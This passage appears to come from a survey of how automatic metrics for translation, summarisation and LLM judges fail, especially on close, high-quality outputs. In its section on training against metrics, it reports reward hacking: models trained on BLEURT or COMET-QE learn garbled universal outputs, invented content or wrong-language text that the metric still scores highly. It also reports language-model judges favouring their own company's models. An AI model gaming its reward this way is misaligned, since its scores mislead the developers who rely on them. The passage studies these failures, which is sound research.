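| COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +0.68 | −3.48 |
| BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.34 | −4.32 |

A gain of 1.16 COMET points normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. That figure doesn't apply here because it comes from systems that mostly didn't select their outputs with COMET. The other metrics don't show how large the real gain was either, since CometKiwi and xCOMET may share COMET's errors, and chrF may penalise good translations with unusual wording.

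WMT's 2024 translation task provides human ratings for a similar system, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding. Metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. Pombal and colleagues calculated each metric's soft pairwise accuracy on comparisons between this system and the others. COMET scored 0.83 across all the other systems, but only 0.68 against GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. xCOMET and MetricX did no better, both scoring 0.82 on all the comparisons and 0.65 on those with the three strong models. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the strong systems are closer in quality, but the results still show that a metric not used for selection is not necessarily more reliable than the one that was.

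Selecting with several metrics is more promising. In human evaluations by Kovacs and colleagues, MBR decoding with an ensemble of metrics produced better translations than MBR decoding with a single metric. An ensemble needs metrics that make different errors. In the simple model, averaging three metrics with correlations of 0.48 and independent errors would raise the correlation to 0.69, and the gain would rise in proportion. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average would reach only 0.51.

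Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations selected without any metric. It then replaces the selected output's COMET scores with these predictions. If COMET overrated a translation and the other metrics didn't, the predicted score will be lower. Against the three strong models, MintAdjust raised soft pairwise accuracy only from 0.678 to 0.685. A later version reached 0.87 on all the comparisons, compared with COMET's 0.83. But it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same human ratings, so selection probably inflated its score too.

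## Training on metric scores

Selecting among candidates requires extra computation for every sentence and leaves the translation model unchanged. Developers can instead use metric scores to retrain the model to produce high-scoring translations directly. Of the 36 teams in WMT's 2025 translation task, about 15 reported preference tuning or reinforcement learning, though this count may include teams whose preference labels came from people rather than metrics.

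### A metric in place of human feedback

In reinforcement learning, the model translates a source text $x$ in several ways, and a score $r(x, y)$ for each translation $y$ serves as its reward. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each translation:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Suppose a model produces three translations with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a metric scores them 60, 80 and 70. The average score, weighted by probability, is 68, so training makes the second and third translations more likely and the first less likely. The model then generates new translations, and the process repeats. Each round of training therefore changes the pool of translations for the next round, whereas reranking chooses from a fixed pool.

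Preference tuning uses pairs of translations. The metric labels one as better, $y_w$, and the other as worse, $y_l$. Xu and colleagues proposed a version for translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). The preference part of its loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a translation, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$. It contains only the label and not the size of the difference in quality, so a pair that differs by one slightly awkward word can count as much as a pair in which one translation is nonsense.

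*InPars+* (2025), a paper on search systems that uses the same method, describes how Xu and colleagues built their pairs. For each source text, they took a human reference, a translation by a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one by the model in training. They then used a reference-free metric to choose which to prefer and which to reject. They wanted to teach the model to avoid translations that are adequate but imperfect, so many of the pairs are close in quality by design.

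### Labels on close pairs

Preference tuning requires a winner for each pair of translations, but a strong model's translations of a sentence are often close in quality, even when nobody selects for close pairs, because most of them are good. In the 2022 English-to-German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same text had equal MQM scores.

Suppose a developer uses a metric to label 10,000 such pairs, and the metric correctly labels 60% of the pairs that have a real difference.

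| Pairs | Number |
|---|---|
| Equally good | 5,300 |
| Different, labelled correctly | 2,820 |
| Different, labelled wrongly | 1,880 |

Only 28% of the labels point to a better translation. If the other labels were random, they would largely cancel out, and the model would still improve slowly because correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by 940.

A consistent bias doesn't cancel out. Suppose one translation in each equally good pair is more literal, and the metric picks it 60% of the time. This creates a surplus of 1,060 labels favouring literal wording, which is larger than the surplus favouring quality. None of the labels on those pairs is wrong, since the translations are equally good, but the model could still learn more about the metric's bias than about good translation.

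### Training against BLEURT

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary translation models and then fine-tuned them on one metric at a time, with 12 candidates per sentence. They tested six translation directions and six metrics, including UniTE, another learned metric. For English to German, the average scores changed as follows by the time each reward peaked:

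| Metric used as the reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |

The model trained on BLEURT produced the same garbled German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences instead of translating them. For another 386, it produced the same review with one letter capitalised. The review praised the location and the helpful staff. BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference.

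The researchers traced the review to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT rewarded them. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a similar fault. When it was the reward for training a German-to-English translation model, the model's most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated.

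This failure is an example of extremal Goodhart. Narrow differences in quality can't explain it, since anyone could tell the hotel review from a translation. Testing BLEURT on the best WMT systems would not have revealed the failure, because none of them translated everything as a hotel review.

The collapse also depended on the language. When Yan and colleagues used BLEURT to train models that translate into English, COMET and UniTE rose and the remaining metrics stayed steady. An earlier study, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), also used BLEURT as a reward and found lower BLEU scores on all three of its main datasets. Some of the translations on which the two metrics disagreed sharply had better word order or more complete content. The study also found cases where rare words changed the BLEURT score a lot although the quality had barely changed.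 A lower BLEU score alone is therefore weak evidence that translations have got worse, but a fall to zero together with hundreds of identical outputs is strong evidence.

### Quality estimation as a reward

Reference-free metrics are attractive as rewards because training with them needs only source texts. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on the language model LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B. In each round, the model generated eight translations of each of 1,024 texts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring translation of each text. They ran 10 or 20 rounds, once with language pairs that have plentiful data and once with pairs that don't.

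With one version of COMET-QE as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of model and data. BLEURT improved at first and then declined in two of these, and fell from the start in the third.

One Chinese-to-English example shows how this could happen. The source was a heading about the rules for drinking a brand of whisky. COMET-QE gave a correct translation 2.84, a version with five invented rules 5.60, and a version in German 4.58. Such errors were rare in early rounds, but whenever one scored highest, the model learned from it and produced more like it, and the number of errors rose sharply late in training.

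He and colleagues responded with a simple filter. They rejected any candidate in the wrong language or with an implausible length relative to the source. These are the average scores for NLLB on the four low-resource directions, which involve English, Ukrainian and Czech:

| Training | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| COMET-QE reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| COMET-QE reward with the filter | 79.3 | 65.9 |

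Without the filter, COMET rose by 16.5 points for Czech to Ukrainian while BLEURT fell by 13.3, so a developer who checked only COMET would have seen an improvement. The researchers read the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors, which confirmed that the translations had got worse, as the drop in BLEURT indicated. COMET and COMET-QE have similar designs and probably share this weakness.

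The gains were also uneven in a way that fits the argument about close pairs. When He and colleagues trained NLLB on the high-resource pairs using another version of COMET-QE and the filter, the two weakest directions gained 19.3 and 14.5 BLEURT points, while the two strongest, English to German and English to Chinese, lost 0.4 and 0.7. However, all four directions shared one model, and the researchers suggest that its capacity went to the directions where rewards were easiest to raise. Larger versions of NLLB gained more than smaller ones, but even the best high-resource model remained below the winners of WMT's 2022 task, so it had room to improve.

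Professional translators compared the filtered version of LLaMA with the model before reward training. They judged the filtered version's translation better or equal in 92.5% of English-to-Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese-to-English cases. These figures include ties, so they show only that the original model seldom won. BLEURT rose by at most 0.7 points for English to Chinese, which suggests that many of those cases were ties. No human raters evaluated the unfiltered model or the low-resource translations.

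A rise followed by a fall is a familiar pattern in research on reward models, which predict human ratings of a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This let them measure the "true" reward at every stage, which would be very expensive with human judges, although that reward was itself a model's score.

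### Gains reported by related metrics

Metrics can also influence training through the choice of data. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 of 10 million existing translation pairs. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on one metric. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

| Examples chosen by | chrF | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
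|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.4 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.6 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 2.86 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 68.5 | 75.3 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 2.66 |

Filtering probably helped, since it beat random selection on most of the metrics, which are of very different kinds. But each of the three learned metrics gives its highest score to the model trained on the data it selected, so the scores can't show which filter is best. The distortion was milder than with MBR decoding, perhaps because filtering only selects existing translations and never rewards the model's own output.

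The same problem affects claims for preference tuning. Pombal and colleagues point out that several methods with reported state-of-the-art results, including contrastive preference optimisation, were evaluated with the same metrics used to optimise them, or similar ones. They also cite Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who found inflated scores after this kind of tuning. The method may well improve translation, but scores from related metrics can't show by how much. Pombal and colleagues left preference tuning out of their experiments and noted a shortage of human ratings for studying it.

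### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

WMT's 2025 translation task provides such ratings for complete systems. The organisers' preliminary ranking combined CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and two versions of GEMBA, run on GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A respectively. Kocmi and colleagues warned about reranking and MBR decoding, and also noted that some teams had optimised their systems for these metrics.

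One of these systems was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it using reinforcement learning, with rewards from xCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA run on another language model, DeepSeek V3. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the official results. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Human raters gave it the highest score in only one, English to Korean, where its lead over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significant. Gemini came first in 13 pairs in the human evaluation, counting one tie.

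Other systems moved as well. The table gives positions among the systems that people rated, leaving out human translations.

| Language pair | System | Reported use of metrics or preference tuning | Automatic position | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Metric rewards | 1 | 7 |
| English to Japanese | In2x | MBR decoding | 2 | 12 |
| English to Japanese | KIKIS | None | 6 | 13 (tied) |
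| English to Japanese | Algharb | Preference tuning, MBR decoding, quality estimation | 7 | 2 |
| English to Japanese | Mistral Medium | None | 10 | 3 |
| English to Russian | CommandA-WMT | Preference tuning, MBR decoding | 2 | 8 |
| English to Russian | Claude 4 | None | 12 | 5 |

The pattern is suggestive but has clear exceptions. Algharb used metrics heavily but rose five places, and KIKIS reported no such use but fell seven.

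Shy-hunyuan-MT's largest fall, from first to 13th for English to Egyptian Arabic, had another likely cause. Human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. CometKiwi, which doesn't take the target language as an input, scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above GPT-4.1. Both versions of GEMBA, whose prompt names the target language, put GPT-4.1 ahead.

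Human judges scored Gemini higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT on translation from English into eight of nine languages (the nine were Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian). GEMBA with GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher in all nine, while xCOMET and MetricX scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher in all nine. Training on xCOMET may have inflated the xCOMET scores, but MetricX had the same error without being one of the reported rewards. GEMBA mostly agreed with the human judges even though a version of it was used as a reward.

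These results can't show that metric training caused the fall. Nobody rated a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without the metric rewards, and the systems differ in their base models, data and decoding. Learned metrics might also underrate Gemini's style, regardless of how its rivals were trained. Any system that comes first on an imperfect measure is likely to decline somewhat, although chance alone is very unlikely to put the same system first 15 times.

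The results also don't show that the training did harm. In ten language pairs, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters. Its translations could have improved a great deal while its metric scores improved even more.

### Remedies

The usual precaution is to train with one metric and evaluate with another. This worked for He and colleagues when they evaluated with BLEURT, but not when they used COMET. Metrics from different companies can also share an error, as xCOMET and MetricX did in 2025.

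Combining metrics in the reward makes it harder for a flaw in one metric to dominate. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT together with either COMET or BERTScore, the hotel reviews disappeared. The entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, was 6.58 bits for the model trained on BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human translations and the maximum for 3,003 sentences. Mixing the BLEURT reward with ordinary training on human translations also prevented the collapse. No humans judged these models, so a flaw shared by all the metrics would have gone unnoticed.

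The evidence from human raters that ensembles of metrics help comes from decoding. Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing among 128 candidates with a single metric gave no better translations than greedy decoding, while the best ensemble gave significantly better ones. That ensemble averaged each candidate's ranks across the metrics. A candidate that one metric ranked first and three others ranked last would have an average rank of about 96, so it would almost certainly lose. Ensembles may protect reinforcement learning less well, because training can keep changing the model until its outputs score well on every metric in the ensemble. WMT's automatic ranking also used an ensemble, and it still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

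The combined ranking did limit some errors, however. For English to Italian, xCOMET gave its highest score to Laniqo, a system that used MBR decoding and quality estimation. The combined ranking ranked Laniqo tenth, and human judges ranked it last of 18 systems.

Developers can also discard pairs that the metric scores almost equally. The model from the previous section, with normally distributed scores, roughly estimates the benefit. A metric with a within-pool correlation of 0.48 would order two random candidates correctly 66% of the time. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight candidates would raise this to 85%. Among uniformly good candidates, where the correlation is 0.33, the figures are 61% and 75%.

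Such a filter reduces random label errors but can make systematic ones worse. In the whisky example, the correct translation and the one with invented rules were 2.76 points apart on COMET-QE. A filter that keeps only pairs with large gaps would keep this one, with the wrong label. The language and length checks used by He et al. would catch it, but they noted that such checks miss fluent inventions of normal length. None of these experiments separately measured the effect of removing close pairs.

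How much human checking a developer needs depends on the kind of failure. The two hotel reviews made up 36% of the output of the model trained on BLEURT, so a person who read ten random translations would have had a 99% chance of seeing one. Confirming a small improvement in a strong model takes thousands of ratings per system, by the earlier estimates.

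## Evidence from summarisation and from language models used as judges

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from translation, but researchers had noticed the same decline in summarisation by 2013, six years before the WMT result. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) cites Rankel and colleagues, who found that the standard metric, ROUGE, agreed less with people when they looked at only the best systems from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), summarisation's counterpart to WMT. ROUGE measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

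### Summaries better than those people had rated

In 2019, most of the summaries with human ratings came from TAC's 2008 and 2009 tasks, and newer systems usually produced better summaries. Peyrard had no human ratings of better summaries, so he tested whether the metrics agreed with each other. If two metrics rank the same summaries in opposite orders, at least one metric must rank many of them incorrectly.

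He produced the summaries with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random selections of sentences and repeatedly recombines the ones that score highest. He ran it separately for each of five metrics and got 160,523 summaries, from random ones to ones near the maximum score. To isolate the range of modern systems, he kept the summaries that beat LexRank, a common baseline, on at least one metric. That left an average of 102 out of 1,763 per topic. These are some of the Kendall correlations between metrics (JS-2 compares how often each pair of words occurs, and S3 is trained on human ratings):

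| Metrics compared | All generated summaries | Summaries rated by people | Top range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |

In the top range, six of the ten pairs of metrics were negatively correlated. On the older summaries, each metric's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.35 to 0.48, so two metrics could be equally good and still disagree a lot. The negative correlations therefore don't show that any metric had become worse at matching human ratings.

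### The same disagreement among poor summaries

In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) took a sample of Peyrard's summaries and divided the scoring range into thirds, using each summary's average score on six metrics.

| Metrics compared | Whole range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
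| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Agreement was lower in every third than over the whole range, as expected from restriction of range. None of the 15 pairs of metrics agreed least in the top third. On CNN/DailyMail, a newer collection of news articles, eight of the 15 did. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that agreement depended on the width of the range, not its level.

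Peyrard anticipated this objection. His top range covered 38% of the full scoring range, slightly more than the 35% covered by the summaries that people had rated, and it contained more summaries per topic. The width of the range alone therefore can't explain why the metrics agreed so much less there.

His selection rule probably explains much of the rest. Within the same pool of summaries, ROUGE-L and JS-2 had a correlation of −0.27 under that rule but 0.32 in the top third. A summary that scored badly on ROUGE-L could enter the top range only by scoring well on another metric, so the rule favoured summaries on which the metrics disagreed.

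Two things distort the correlations within the thirds. If two summaries have the same average score but differ on one metric, they must differ in the opposite direction on at least one other, which lowers the correlations in every third. Bhandari and colleagues also left out correlations that weren't statistically significant, which probably raised the average correlations.

Peyrard also pointed out that, among the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric, the share that beat it on all the metrics fell as the given summary got better. Bhandari and colleagues found the same decline when they replaced the metric scores with random numbers, so the decline is not evidence about real metrics.

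### Strong summarisers judged by people

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected human ratings of 25 strong, newer systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They split each reference summary into short facts, and crowd workers marked which facts they could infer from a system's summary. In one example about a football match, the system's summary contained seven of 13 facts. It included Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto but left out that the team had reached the semi-finals.

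Eleven of the systems were extractive, which copy sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive, which write new ones. The researchers ran a top-N analysis on each type and on both together. ROUGE-2's correlation with the human scores stayed high among the best abstractive systems and rose among the best extractive ones. For the combined set, the metrics' correlations fell as N decreased, and some became negative.

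A metric that ranks systems correctly within each type but not across types probably gives one type scores that are too high. BLEU had a similar weakness in translation, where it was much less reliable for comparing systems from different teams than for comparing two versions of one system.

Results were worse on the older TAC data. In the 2009 set, ROUGE-2 correlated negatively with human judgments whenever the analysis included fewer than the top 50 systems. Chance is less likely to explain this than a result from the four systems in a typical WMT analysis, but Bhandari and colleagues did not test any of their top-N results for significance.

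ROUGE-2 may have done well on the newer systems partly because of how the human scores were produced. The workers checked how much of the reference each summary contained, which is close to what ROUGE-2 measures. A summary that included different but equally important facts would score lower on both. Translators using MQM mark errors without relying on a reference, so their ratings are a more independent test of a metric.

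Another metric, MoverScore, correlated with human scores at 0.74 across extractive summaries of the same article, but at only 0.05 across the systems' average scores. Small biases toward particular systems could cause this difference.

### Half a ROUGE point

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then calculated Kendall correlations using only pairs of systems whose metric scores were that close. Their two datasets were SummEval, with 16 systems, and the set of 25 systems just described.

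| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, 25 systems | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

For BERTScore, the close pairs are the 20% with the smallest gaps. A correlation of 0.08 means that the system people preferred had the higher ROUGE-1 score in 54% of pairs. The BLEU curve for translation implies about 55% agreement at a gap of half a point, although a ROUGE point and a BLEU point don't represent the same difference in quality.

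As the gap between two systems' scores on an imperfect metric shrinks to zero, the metric's ability to pick the better system falls towards chance. Deutsch and colleagues found that the typical published improvement was small enough for this to happen. Their estimates are rough, since 20% of the SummEval pairs is only 24, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points even if the pairs were independent. The human rankings were also unstable. Two rankings based on different samples of 100 articles would have a correlation of at most about 0.8 to 0.85.

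As with the BLEU curve, the close pairs include weak systems as well as strong ones, so the result doesn't show that metrics are worse at judging good summaries.

### System output scored above human text

In translation, many metrics ranked human translations below machine output that professionals considered worse. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether this also happens when systems describe images and videos. Each item had several human-written texts. They scored each human text against the others, then scored a system's output against the same references. These are the BLEU scores:

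| Task | Human text | System output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| English image captions | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| English video captions | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Chinese video captions | 17.3 | 25.3 |

Across five metrics and these four tasks, the system scored higher in 14 of 20 comparisons and tied in one. The exceptions were all in translation and English video captions. BERTScore, for instance, scored the human translations slightly higher.

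A likely reason is that people describe the same picture in many ways, while a trained system tends to produce the most typical description, which overlaps with more of the references. A caption with typical wording can score well even when it is useless. Using "A man is playing" as the caption for every video in one test set gave a BLEU score of 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a leading system. Changing every "woman" to "man" in a set of human captions lowered BLEU by only 0.3 points.

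Nobody rated the captions for this experiment, so some system captions may really have been better than hastily written human ones. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the translation results.

### Language models that rank other models

Developers now often ask one language model to judge the answers of others. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 judges on 63 systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Forty of the judges were made by asking each of ten language models for scores in four different ways, and the other eight were reward models. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

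The best judge's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the human one, which means that it ordered about 91% of pairs correctly. These systems varied widely in quality. In a group with a quarter of the spread, the same judge would order about 74% of pairs correctly, according to the restriction-of-range formula, even if its scores were just as accurate.

Some errors affected the top of the ranking. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges with larger biases generally produced worse rankings. These biases resemble those von Däniken and colleagues found in translation metrics.

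Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used fewer systems and newer judges. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of answers on which Chatbot Arena users had already voted. The answers came from nine systems, which make 36 pairs of systems. The last column covers the 23 pairs that the human votes clearly separated, and shows how many of each judge's statistically significant conclusions were correct.

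| Judge | System pairs in the human order | Correct conclusions on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

The systems, the answers and the votes were the same for every judge, so a narrow range of quality can't explain why Haiku did so much better than Luna. With only nine systems, the rankings alone can't show whether a judge's errors are random or biased. A comparison by company suggests bias, because Luna favoured Anthropic's models far more than the voters did, and three of the other four judges favoured models from their own company.

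Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge does not remove its bias. On 22 of the 23 pairs where the human preference was largest, 25 verdicts from Haiku reliably reproduced that preference, while at least 50 human votes were needed on eight pairs. Luna failed to do so reliably on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100. Wei and Jia found the same combination of low noise and lasting bias in translation metrics.

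Developers without human votes often check one judge against a judge from another company. Haiku and Luna agreed on a significant winner in eight of the 23 clear pairs and were right about seven, but they reached no shared conclusion on the other 15. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 and were wrong about one.

The comparison with top-N results in translation is limited because Han and Kim chose systems with many votes, which aren't necessarily the best ones, and because each vote records one user's preference, with no expert rating to check it against. Haiku's judgements may match the voters' preferences more closely than Opus's do, even if Haiku is no better at recognising correct answers. With roughly 120 votes per pair, a system also had to win about 59% of them for its lead to be significant, so the votes couldn't reliably rank the closest pairs.

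Han and Kim also describe a larger test by Arena (2026), the company behind the website. Twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. This low agreement may reflect disagreement among users rather than poor judging. If users typically split 61 to 39 on such pairs, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would do no better. Arena also found that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This is clearer evidence of a fault, because random voting errors wouldn't favour each judge's own answers.

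### Why a good ranking can hide guesses on close pairs

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked language models to compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order. For the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times in 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in human rating, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. A much weaker model, Gemma-3-4B, did so in only 9% of the closest pairs. Yet its overall ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69.

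In a ranking of 200 texts, swapping two neighbours barely reduces overall accuracy, while putting a poor text above an excellent one reduces it a lot. A judge can therefore rank texts of widely varying quality well even if it orders close pairs no better than chance. Brocai and Becker argue that researchers should mostly ignore inconsistency on close pairs when choosing a judge, but add that such pairs matter more on leaderboards of closely matched models.

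Some of the difficulty with close pairs would remain even with perfect human ratings. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared pairs of scientific candidates on a property with known values. It was near chance on pairs with the closest values and right about 65% of the time on those furthest apart. Judging a scientific property is a different task from judging text, so only the rise in accuracy with distance is comparable.

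Researchers who want difficult cases sometimes select items on which human raters disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that selecting items this way automatically lowers the raters' measured agreement with each other and can make a language model look like a better judge than the raters. The paper also reports that a human rater treated as the judge could gain the same apparent advantage.

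### Reward models and their benchmarks

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often the model picks the better of two responses. Gera and colleagues found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench didn't always rank systems better. They suggest that some newer reward models may be overfitted to the benchmark, since their developers aim to do well on it. Accuracy on single responses also doesn't measure whether a reward model's errors favour particular systems.

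*JudgeBench* (2024) uses harder pairs, in which the judge has to detect subtle errors. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing. In JuStRank, however, a version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking of 63 systems. The two tests use different standards, but we would expect this contrast from a judge that detects large differences in quality and misses small ones.

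Arena recently reported a more favourable result. It trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, then used it in place of voters to score every model released afterwards. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. A high correlation across all the new models could hide mistakes among the best few, as BLEU's 0.97 did in 2019, but most of the scores also fell well within the live scores' margins of error. The reward model had the advantage of training on recent votes from the same website, whereas translation metrics are trained on old ratings.
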